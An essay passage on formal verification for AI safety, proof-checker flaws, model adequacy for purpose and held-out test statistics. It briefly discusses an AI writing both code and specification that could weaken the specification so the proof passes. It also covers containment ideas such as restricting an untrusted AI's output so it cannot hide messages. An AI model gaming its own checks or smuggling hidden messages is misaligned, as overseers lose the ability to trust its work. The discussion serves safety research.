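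Ammann makes the task easier in several other ways. The specification can list the states the system must avoid instead of capturing everything people value. A proof may cover only a short period, after which the system needs a new proof or must shut down. Engineers can add a monitor that hands control to a simpler system if observations contradict the world model. She limits the programme to areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as supply chains and electricity grids, and excludes chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. She also notes that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one requires people to write them down, so others can inspect them. This is an advantage over a trained network, whose assumptions nobody can read.

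One of her examples also bears on Smith's view of simulation. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulator fitted to data. The contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Games against human opponents could establish that the approximation was good enough, but more games in the simulator could not have.

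### Whether the world model can be wide enough

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and will not yield strong guarantees about physical events any time soon. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of flaws in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If software failures are separate from the other causes, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

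The most disputed case is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it will not make anything dangerous. Dickson thinks that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating an entire human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that a bound on the effects would be enough, without a precise prediction. She argues that one could prove a virus can't infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let the virus in. This would require modelling only a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. She accepts that the method would also reject some useful gene therapies, for the sake of caution, and acknowledges that her wider scheme for biological defence is beyond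 current abilities.

This answers much of Dickson's objection about computing power, but not his observation that DNA can do harm in more than one way. Someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's genome, and a model of how viruses enter cells does not cover that. More cautious assumptions about how strongly proteins bind would not help, because the model omits this route to harm entirely. Similarly, the designers in 1960 could have allowed for missiles of any speed and still left out the Moon. Widening the range worked in the braking example because the engineers already had a variable for deceleration.

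The designers could instead have written a far more permissive model, in which an echo may come from anything, including the Moon. That model would have been sound, but they would have been unable to prove that an alarm meant an attack. They would have learned from this failure that radar echoes alone were not enough evidence. Probably the best argument for the approach is that an engineer who insists on a sound model may learn more from failed proofs than from successful ones.

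Hatfield-Dodds doubts that sound models will allow many useful proofs. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he calls the idea "risible" and asks for a demonstration. In his talk, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because engineers must then convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they list what could go wrong and examine each item directly. He also complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but the dangers of near-future AI in general when asked why it matters.

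This complaint has some merit. Ammann wants to contain dangers that include AI systems able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked her how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Her design partly avoids the question by keeping people from dealing with the AI system directly. If the verifier also has a proof that a problem has only one correct solution, the system can only give that solution or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information and has no room for a hidden message. The method therefore needs no model of psychology, but in its strict form it works only for tasks with a unique answer that someone can specify formally. The commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work those tasks make up.

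Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if it reaches people who can solve it. Steve Omohundro, who proposed the DNA machine with the physicist Max Tegmark, explains in another comment on the essay that they had a much simpler specification in mind. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes only sequences on that list. This would spare the engineers from proving anything about biology and the board from having to understand software. It meets most of Dickson's objections, but a buyer still has to know that the machine on the bench is the one described in the proof, with no faulty part or hidden back door. Dickson thinks that would take continual physical inspection.

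### Proofs written by AI

According to Smith, people in 1985 could verify programs of up to several hundred lines. The main obstacle has been labour, because formal proofs are usually much longer than the ones people write for each other. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. In September 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow suggested on his blog, Computational Complexity, that the factor is very large in his field, which would explain why people had formalised so few of its theorems.

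Seven weeks later he was reporting that OpenAI had refuted one of the field's central conjectures, with a formal proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result, which AI produced. The conjecture, called the exponential time hypothesis, concerned a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT, in which one has to decide whether n variables can be made true or false so as to satisfy m conditions, each involving three variables. It held that for some constant c > 0 every method of solving the puzzle takes at least 2^(cn) steps. The new algorithm takes

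(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

steps. The O hides constant factors. Since log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c, and the hypothesis is false.

The formal proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Readers therefore don't have to follow the argument, but they do have to know what it establishes, and Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) stresses that people still have to do this part. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier release of AI-generated mathematics that made this manageable by listing its twelve main statements and the axioms behind each, so that a reviewer could read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The exact statement can still matter. OpenAI's Lean proof,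 for example, gives a slightly weaker bound than the accompanying paper. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the paper's exact bound cannot rely on the Lean version.

Some formal proofs show only that a conclusion holds if some assumption does. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company Logical Intelligence soon had its own AI system translate the result into Lean. A mathematician who examined the translation reports in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that it showed that the result follows from a deep theorem of number theory. The translation did not prove that theorem, but this was harmless because mathematicians already knew it. A safety proof likewise shows that a system is safe if the world model is sound. But there is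 no known proof that a model of a road or a patient is sound, so the evidence for that has to come from observation.

Two other announcements show that calling a proof "machine-verified" does not establish that its conclusion is true. The P versus NP problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* advertises a Lean proof that they cannot, and Arthanari (2026), in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, announces one that they can. These conclusions contradict each other, and the problem remains open. Mintpath's proof uses two axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's kernel checks the steps from the axioms and definitions to the conclusion, but people have to judge whether the axioms are true and whether the definitions mean what their names suggest.

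The checking software can also be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find a flaw that let a malicious program get a false theorem past Lean's kernel. Days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of numbers, which the kernel accepted because of a different flaw. A separate checker called nanoda did not have that flaw, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that it had another, and that Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both. In September, after Anthropic's model Claude had written a genuine and enormous formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny bogus one that Lean marked as checked because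 of an error in how Lean cuts up strings of text.

These flaws matter for guaranteed safe AI because the verifier may have to check proofs from an untrusted AI system. They are also relatively easy to fix. A proof of an obvious falsehood clearly shows that something is wrong, and *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* records that Lean's developers pushed a fix for the Collatz flaw one hour after receiving the report. A wrong world model, however, may give no sign of error until the system encounters something the model omits.

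Proofs about ordinary software have had both kinds of problem. The lean-zip project converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every input. The proved code contained no errors, but someone later found two bugs outside it. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct.

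In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes applying the same idea to a network that learned to add numbers. His team's software extracted the network's algorithm, rewrote it as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. It is also one of the cases that Ladkin had in mind, because addition has an exact mathematical definition. No comparable definition of a pedestrian exists, so there is no exact specification that a similar proof could show SMIRK's detector meets.

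### What cheaper proofs leave to other evidence

A simple inequality separates what a proof supplies from what it doesn't. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability that harm occurs while the world stays within the model, and δ the probability that the world departs from the model. Then:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the total is about one in a thousand, and a better proof that reduced ε to zero would barely change it. Proofs that take less work to produce reduce ε, but they don't directly reduce δ, which people have to estimate from experience of the world.

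How much proofs help therefore depends on which term is larger. Nancy Leveson, an expert on accidents involving software, thinks it is the second. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The quotation includes no count to support her judgement, but it fits the Moon, the Uber crash in Tempe and the missing specification in lean-zip. Proofs are more promising in computer security, because many attacks exploit errors in the code and much of a program's environment is other software. Ammann cites a US defence research programme that showed formal methods could eliminate exploitable bugs, and attributes their limited use to the labour they require. AI may now remove that obstacle.

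Making proofs easier to produce may also help people write better specifications. Smith observed that programmers find errors in their models while attempting proofs, so more attempts will presumably reveal more errors. Ammann suggests having AI tools search a specification for surprising consequences. For Smith's factoring program, such a tool could have listed 1 and 14 among the permitted answers before anyone ran the code. It would have helped less at Thule, because searching a model's consequences won't find an object missing from the model.

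Smith noted that people who try to prove a program correct almost always adjust both the program and the specification until the two agree. An AI system that writes both could make them agree by weakening the specification. The main protection is a person reading the specification carefully. Twelve mathematical statements are easy enough to read, but a world model of a city street would be far longer, and a reader would have to look for what it omits.

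Michael Jackson, a software engineer known for his work on requirements, argues in *Correctness by Construction* (2020), an email to other safety engineers, that a formal model of physical things is always imperfect because the physical world is not a formal system. Smith had regretted the lack of a theory of how models relate to the world, but Jackson would prefer a discipline. By this he means working habits for finding where model and reality disagree and limiting the damage, much like the habits programmers have developed to prevent certain coding errors. Some scholars are more pessimistic and hold that nobody can validate a model of an open system at all.

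Smith pointed out that people seldom trust a program because of a proof. They trust it after it has worked reasonably well for a long time where they need it, with some failures along the way. The missile defence software that the United States was planning in 1985 would have had at least ten million lines, and he hoped that it would never be tested that way.

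## From validating a model to asking whether it is adequate for a purpose

In the early 1990s the United States was considering burying its most radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Scientists could not wait thousands of years to see whether groundwater would carry the waste away, so they simulated it, and reports on the site often called such models "verified" or "validated". The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can establish this for any model of a natural system. They wrote about groundwater and the chemistry of rocks, but thought the same was doubtless true of many AI models.

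They use "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, a much stronger claim than that a program meets its specification. They accept that people can prove things about the mathematics inside a model. But when a simulation reproduces a known exact solution, this establishes only that the two results match, which is close to what Smith called relative consistency.

### Why a good fit does not make a model true

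Oreskes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a writer who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but a friend finds that she has gone out and concludes that her statement was false. She went out because her mother had died. Her statement was incomplete because it did not allow for such events. The friend could have determined whether the statement was true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the description can affect the outcome.

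Unlike mathematics, the ground under Nevada is not closed in this sense. A modeller has to enter a figure for how easily water passes through each block of rock. The blocks may be kilometres wide, but the measurements come from much smaller samples, because measuring all the rock would mean digging it up.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is true either. If the friend finds the writer at home and concludes that it is raining, he may be wrong, because she could have stayed in on a sunny day. Modellers make the same mistake when they reason that a true model would predict the data, the data match, and so the model is true. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a different model may predict the same data.

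A standard groundwater formula gives an example. Water moves through sand at a speed of

v = K · i / n

Here K measures how easily the sand lets water through, i is the slope of the water table, and n is the share of the sand's volume that is empty space. Suppose the slope is 0.01 and dye travels 100 metres in 200 days, or 0.5 metres a day. A model with K = 10 metres a day and n = 0.2 predicts this speed exactly, and so does a model with K = 20 and n = 0.4. At least one of them is wrong, but its two errors cancel, so repeating the dye test cannot reveal this. The second model predicts twice as much water flowing through the ground (K · i), which matters when estimating how much contaminated water will reach a river.

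Modellers usually calibrate a model, which means adjusting its uncertain inputs until the output fits the observations. Some hydrologists calibrate on one part of their data and check the model against the rest, much as machine learning developers hold back test data. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fits the held-back data poorly, and the modellers then adjust the inputs again. The held-back data then becomes part of the calibration and can no longer serve as an independent check.

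The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses "empirical adequacy" to mean a theory's agreement with what people can observe. Oreskes and colleagues call the agreement between calibrated models and data "forced empirical adequacy", because modellers adjust the models again with each new batch of data. Such a fit is weak evidence, since a modeller who can adjust enough inputs can make many wrong models fit.

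The purely logical part of this argument shows only that we can't be certain a model is correct, which is true of any claim about the physical world. People can't be certain that a bridge will stand tomorrow, but they still have good reasons to cross it. Oreskes and colleagues accept that many varied observations can make a model more probable. They call this confirmation, and say that it is always partial.

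Their evidence about forecasts is more worrying. They cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared old groundwater models' predictions with what had happened. None of the predictions was accurate. Typically, the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in it, and several had calibrated on records too short to include the full range of natural conditions. Five models are too few to give a failure rate, but a good fit to past data clearly did not make these models' predictions accurate.

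### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker shares this worry about overconfidence, but thinks that talk of confirming a model also encourages it. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she points out that scientists usually know their model is false because they put idealisations into it, so it makes little sense to collect evidence that it is true. People who hear that observations have "confirmed the model" may also trust it on questions where its idealisations make it unreliable. Parker proposes instead testing the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a stated purpose. If the second groundwater model is the wrong one, it is still adequate for predicting when the dye will arrive, though not for predicting how much water will arrive.

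She gives two definitions, for a model M and a purpose P:

- M is adequate for P in an instance of use if and only if using M in that instance achieves P.
- M is adequate for P in a type of use if and only if, in uses of that type, people using M are very likely to achieve P.

Under the definition for a single instance, a model can be adequate by luck. If a climate scientist uses a model to conclude correctly that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming, the model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often mislead her about other changes. The definition for a type of use requires reliability. Parker's example is a model for predicting whether the sea will rise above hazardous levels at points on the US coast within 48 hours. It is adequate if forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure in usual conditions, are very likely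 to predict this correctly. The required likelihood depends on what is at stake. Assurance requires adequacy for a type of use, because it concerns uses that have not happened yet.

Whether a model is adequate depends jointly on the target, the user, the method of use, the background circumstances and the goal. A model with very accurate equations can fail to explain anything to users who cannot follow them. An idealisation can be harmless with one way of estimating the starting conditions but ruin the predictions with another. Making a model more accurate therefore doesn't always make it more useful.

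Oreskes and colleagues treat cancelling errors as a hidden defect, but Parker counts them as one way for a model to be adequate, provided that they cancel reliably in the type of use concerned. Weather forecasters, for example, routinely correct a model's output for known biases. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) go further, arguing that for many purposes a theory need not fit the observations at all closely. Allowing for cancelling errors makes tests harder to interpret, because someone who finds a large error in one part of a model can't tell whether it matters without knowing what the other parts do.

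### One classifier in two hospitals

Suppose a classifier helps doctors decide which patients with a swollen leg need a scan for a blood clot. It flags 95% of the patients who have a clot and clears 60% of those who don't. The hospital that developed it scans everyone the classifier flags and sends the others home unscanned. It aims for no more than 1% of that unscanned group to have a clot.

One in ten of this hospital's patients has a clot. Of every 1,000 patients, the classifier clears 5 with a clot and 540 without. So 5 of the 545 patients it clears, or 0.9%, have a clot, and the classifier is adequate. A second hospital then buys it. Each row of the table changes one condition from the first hospital and keeps the rest the same.

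| What differs at the second hospital | Sent home unscanned, per 1,000 | Of these, with a clot | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 545 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Target: clots are twice as common | 490 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Method: the laboratory's blood test reads low | 640 | 10 | 1.6% |
| User: doctors ignore one flag in five | 636 | 24 | 3.8% |
| Circumstances: no scanner at weekends | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

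When clots are more common, the classifier recognises each kind of patient just as well, but it clears more people who have a clot and fewer who don't. Something similar can happen in practice. The Wells score, which is used to diagnose clots in the leg, came from studies of patients at specialist clinics. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports that the score does not adequately rule out clots in patients who see a general practitioner. A different mix of patients can change a model's performance even if each symptom affects the risk in the same way everywhere.

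In the row about the blood test, the low readings cause the classifier to flag only 90% of the clots and clear 70% of the other patients. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that measuring inputs differently in validation and in use substantially affected the performance of models that predict when an event will happen. If the second hospital knew about its low readings, it could correct them, and the correction would become part of its method.

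The classifier gives the same outputs even when the doctors ignore one flag in five, so testing the outputs alone could not detect the problem. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists alarm fatigue among the reasons a valid model can fail in a hospital. It also lists the opposite fault, automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm when their own judgement would have been right. At weekends, the flagged patients go home with an appointment for Monday, and even a perfect classifier would not bring the rate below 10%.

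Finally, suppose only the goal changes. The second hospital wants to give blood thinners to everyone the classifier flags, without scanning them. Of the 455 people it flags in every 1,000, only 95 have a clot, so about four in five would take a drug they don't need.

Parker argues that when a classifier is judged inadequate because a scanner is closed, the judgement applies only to that context of use, and the best remedy may not involve changing the model. This is a reply to the objection that such a judgement is unfair to the classifier. The hospital could open the scanner at weekends, but it still needs to know whether its current arrangement will work.

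Medical researchers have reached a similar view without drawing on the philosophy. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a study at one new site is a snapshot of one place, period and group of patients. It also criticises common rules for declaring success, such as an AUC above 0.7, or a margin of error that includes the figure the developers originally reported. The margin-of-error rule perversely favours smaller studies, because their wider margins make it easier to pass. Wong and colleagues advised hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model to validate its accuracy locally, but also to address how it is used, by planning how staff will handle false alarms and finding ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

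### Who sets the purpose

Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a version of the adequacy view. Researchers working on nuclear waste had written that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had suggested that when the data are too uncertain to meet a performance criterion, modellers should replace the criterion with one that is more plausible but still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues made the same complaint about this suggestion, asking who decides what is acceptable.

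Parker similarly recommends that people who are unsure whether a model is adequate for a demanding purpose look for an easier purpose that still interests them. Parker was answering the philosopher Joel Katzav, who had objected that evaluators often can't tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a stated margin. Katzav would rather ask whether its results are "real possibilities", meaning roughly that there is no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose.

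This is good advice for research but risky in a safety argument. A company that cannot show that its classifier keeps the rate of missed clots below 1% might show that it keeps the rate below 3%, and then truthfully call it adequate for that purpose, even if 3% is too high. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that assessments of scientific work should consider practical and social goals as well as the pursuit of knowledge. This would at least make the choice of limit explicit, though someone would still have to choose it.

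### Data collected for another purpose

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, extend the view to data and reject the idea that data simply mirror the world. A rain gauge reading of 35 millimetres depends on both the rainfall and the wind, which keeps some rain out of the gauge. Correcting for wind might give 41 millimetres, which could be slightly too high. The uncorrected reading is good enough to establish that more than 10 millimetres fell. A meteorologist who knows the rainfall from another source could also use the reading to estimate the wind.

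A dataset's adequacy depends partly on what else its user has. Bokulich and Parker call data adequate given certain resources if the user has the knowledge, tools and other data needed to achieve the purpose with that dataset in some coherent way. For example, a year of gauge readings might give the annual rainfall to within 8%. Someone who needs it to within 5% can still use the readings if she has good wind records and a formula for correcting for wind.

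People often use data for purposes its collectors never had in mind. The Mars rover Curiosity carries motion sensors that help it stay upright on steep ground. Kevin Lewis and colleagues recalibrated the sensors' readings to measure how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp. They inferred that the rock below was too light to have ever been buried under five kilometres of sediment, which helped settle how the mountain formed.

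Bokulich and Parker observe that machine learning can find useful patterns in very large datasets even when the data contain many errors. This works best when the errors are random and average out. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, like the one in the care management algorithm's cost records.

One recommendation is to record why someone collected a dataset and what others have done to it since. People who collect data guard against the errors that would spoil their own work and tolerate others, so anyone who reuses the data needs to know which errors they guarded against and which they tolerated.

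Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that when different people generate and use data, adequacy for purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate it. Her case comes from software analysis of the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. With any public database, the people who clean the data know what they discarded but can't judge whether it mattered to a study nobody has thought of yet, while the people who later run that study know its purpose but may not know what is missing.

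Better records would solve part of this problem, and some users can evaluate other people's data well without them. Gauerhof and colleagues, for example, could see what a public collection of driving videos lacked just by looking at it. But they could not have discovered by looking if someone had deleted every blurred frame. Wallis's objection is strongest where the processing leaves no trace in the finished dataset. It means that sometimes nobody can apply the standard of adequacy, though it doesn't show that adequacy is the wrong standard.

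### What people can establish before use

The most direct way to test reliability is to take a sample of real uses and count how often people achieve the purpose. Parker notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the sample's size and whether it is random. But this test requires people to use the model before they know whether it is reliable. The second hospital could approximate this test by running the classifier for a few months without showing doctors the results, as Dutta and colleagues did with their sepsis model. This would reveal a difference in the patients or the blood tests, but not whether doctors ignore flags, because they wouldn't see any. To find that out, the hospital would need a trial on real patients, who would bear some of the risk.

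For some purposes, even a trial is not feasible. Engineers who model how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor want to test the model before an accident happens. They can check it against the spread of other materials in other places, but Parker says success there may be only weak evidence that the model is adequate for its purpose if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills.

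She also describes a Dutch study of a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. The model covered several climate scenarios, of which at most one will happen. The researchers checked whether it reproduced past water levels in important lakes, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. They answered yes to a series of such questions and concluded that the model was adequate. Parker observes that they did not explain why those answers, taken together, were enough. Reviewers of an assurance case face the same difficulty, since each supporting item may be sound while the list is incomplete.

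It is often easier to show in advance that a model is inadequate than to show that it is adequate. If a climate model contains no ocean currents, we can tell from its design alone that it can't predict how the currents will change. A reviewer could have found the missing category in Uber's software by reading its design, without any driving.

Evidence can also show that a model is inadequate for one purpose without showing that it is inadequate for another. Several recent climate models performed well on many measures but implied that the Earth is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than decades of earlier work had suggested. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists then gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate some other variables.

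The nuclear waste researchers whom Oreskes and colleagues criticised thought it wasteful to test a model on matters irrelevant to the regulations, since it might fail there and still be good enough. Oreskes and colleagues answered that varied tests support the ideas behind the model and help to find its limits. The researchers are more persuasive when a model can be tested directly. If the classifier has worked on thousands of patients like the next one, its mistakes on other kinds of patients hardly matter. But nobody can directly test a forecast about waste in the distant future, so confidence in it has to come from understanding why the model works. Varied tests are one of the few ways to check that understanding.

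### Systems with no fixed purpose

Companies sell large language models for many tasks, including drafting letters, writing code and answering medical questions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts these models with systems built for one task, whose evaluators can define the possible inputs and limit the uses. Evaluators of general-purpose systems instead test broad abilities such as reasoning. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, adds that whether an output is fit for use depends on the task and the user.

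On Parker's definitions, such a model can be adequate or inadequate only relative to a purpose and a type of use. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge notes can specify both, and can then test the whole arrangement, including the instructions to the model and the staff who read the summaries. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) concludes that end users ultimately need this kind of evaluation. Tests of broad abilities still have some value. Parker allows evaluators to study a model's features before they have a purpose in mind, as long as they don't treat the results as showing that the model is adequate.

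The company that releases the model can't list every use, but it can name some purposes it wants nobody to achieve, such as making a weapon. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) says avoiding harm is probably the main focus of evaluation at this stage, because the benefits depend so much on how others apply the model.

For harmful purposes, the important definition is a weaker one that Parker mentions but sets aside. Under this definition, a model is adequate for a purpose if some possible way of using it would let someone achieve the purpose at least sometimes. Developers want to show that their model is not adequate in this sense for making a weapon. A single success by a tester would prove that it is adequate, but a more skilled user, or one with better tools, might succeed even if testers fail a hundred times.

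## What a held-out test establishes, and the assumptions behind larger claims

A held-out test seems to avoid most of the trouble modellers have in validating groundwater and climate models, because developers can count a model's mistakes without a theory of the target. They can measure how often a model misidentifies photographs of dogs even if nobody can explain what makes a photograph look like a dog or how the model recognises one.

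Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the held-out test as the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Developers may do anything they like with the training data, as long as they rank their models on the test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the method's dominance to DARPA, the American military research agency. In the 1960s the AI researchers it funded promised far more than they delivered, and two of them asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. In the late 1980s DARPA began judging projects by their scores on shared problems with unseen test data, which let it compare two programs without understanding either. In 2024 two researchers received a Nobel Prize for models that had far outperformed every earlier method in a contest of this kind to predict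 protein structures.

### What the statistics guarantee

For a model f and n test pairs, the empirical error is the average loss on the test data:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of test examples that the model gets wrong. The expected error is the average loss over the whole distribution that the test pairs come from:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

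This is the error rate that developers would find if they could go on testing for ever with examples of the same kind. They can compute R̂ but want to know R. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from R̂ to R a generalisation inference, and give three conditions that together justify it:

- The test data are independent of the model, so developers have not used them to build or choose it.
- Each test pair is an independent draw from the same distribution.
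- There are enough test pairs.

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 shows how many pairs are enough. For a single model, fixed before the test, and a loss between 0 and 1:

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Suppose developers test an image classifier on 50,000 photographs and want 95% confidence. They set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.69 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0061

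If the model gets 24% of the photographs wrong, its expected error is therefore very likely between 23.4% and 24.6%. At most one test set in twenty would give an estimate off by more than 0.6 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so this margin is the same for a ten-line program, a network with billions of parameters and someone guessing at random. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many photographs.

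A single test set can also serve many models. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) gives the bound for T models, which is the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality multiplied by T. With 1,000 models, the margin grows from 0.6 to only 1.0 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate. It allows about 550 models if developers want every score to be within one point of its true value. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, did the exact calculation for models that are right 75.6% of the time and found that the same 50,000 photographs would be enough for 257,397 of them.

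### How the conditions fail

The figure of 257,397 assumes that developers choose all the models before seeing any scores. In practice, they use the scores to decide what to try next. Suppose someone submits a thousand sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test, discards those that score below half, and takes a majority vote of the rest. The vote will score well above half on that test but will be no better than a coin toss on new questions.

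According to Mania and colleagues, the error in the scores grows roughly as √(log k / n) when k models are fixed in advance and tested on n examples, but it can grow as √(k/n) with a strategy like the majority vote. For a thousand models and 50,000 photographs, these come to about 1 and 14 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. Oreskes and colleagues had made the same complaint about hydrologists who readjust a model each time it fails on held-back data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse test data safely by adding random noise to the reported scores, so that developers learn less about particular test examples.

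Information about the test data can also reach the model in less obvious ways. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, warns against the common practice of using a whole dataset to pick the most promising variables and only then splitting it into training and test parts. By then, the test data have already influenced the model. Splitting a single dataset also can't remove what the two parts have in common, such as the laboratory that made the measurements.

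The requirement of independent draws is easy to violate without noticing, because n is the number of independent draws, not the number of files. For example, SMIRK's final test images of a child all showed the same simulated boy. They are good evidence of how the model performs on that boy at different distances and angles, but for children in general they are closer to a sample of one, however many images the team generated.

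### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to compare image classifiers. Its makers searched the web for pictures of 1,000 kinds of object and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm what each one showed. Hundreds of research teams then tuned their models against the same 50,000 validation images for most of a decade, so their scores seemed likely to overstate how accurate the models would be on new images.

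For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from Flickr, as the original team had, restricted them to a similar period, and gave workers on the same platform almost the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

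A drop of 11 points is far outside Hoeffding's margin of 0.6. Recht and colleagues separated three possible causes. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, let S′ and D′ be the new ones, and write L for the model's error on each:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The last bracket is the effect of chance in the choice of new images, which should rarely exceed one point with 10,000 images. The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, measures how much years of tuning had inflated the old scores. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If tuning were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, since their developers had seen the most earlier results. Across all models, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues note that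 tuning could still have inflated every score by the same amount, and this pattern would not reveal it.

Mania and colleagues suggest that heavy reuse of test sets did little damage because the models tested were so similar. Pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Testing a model much like earlier ones gives its developers few new chances to get a high score by luck.

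That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues tested this by building three new sets from the same pool of candidates, varying only how often workers had to agree that an image showed the object. For the original images, workers agreed 71% of the time.

| Images chosen for the new set | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
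| --- | --- | --- |
| A mix intended to match the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images that the most workers picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which one was used. That is more than the difference between the best and worst of the neural networks that followed AlexNet.

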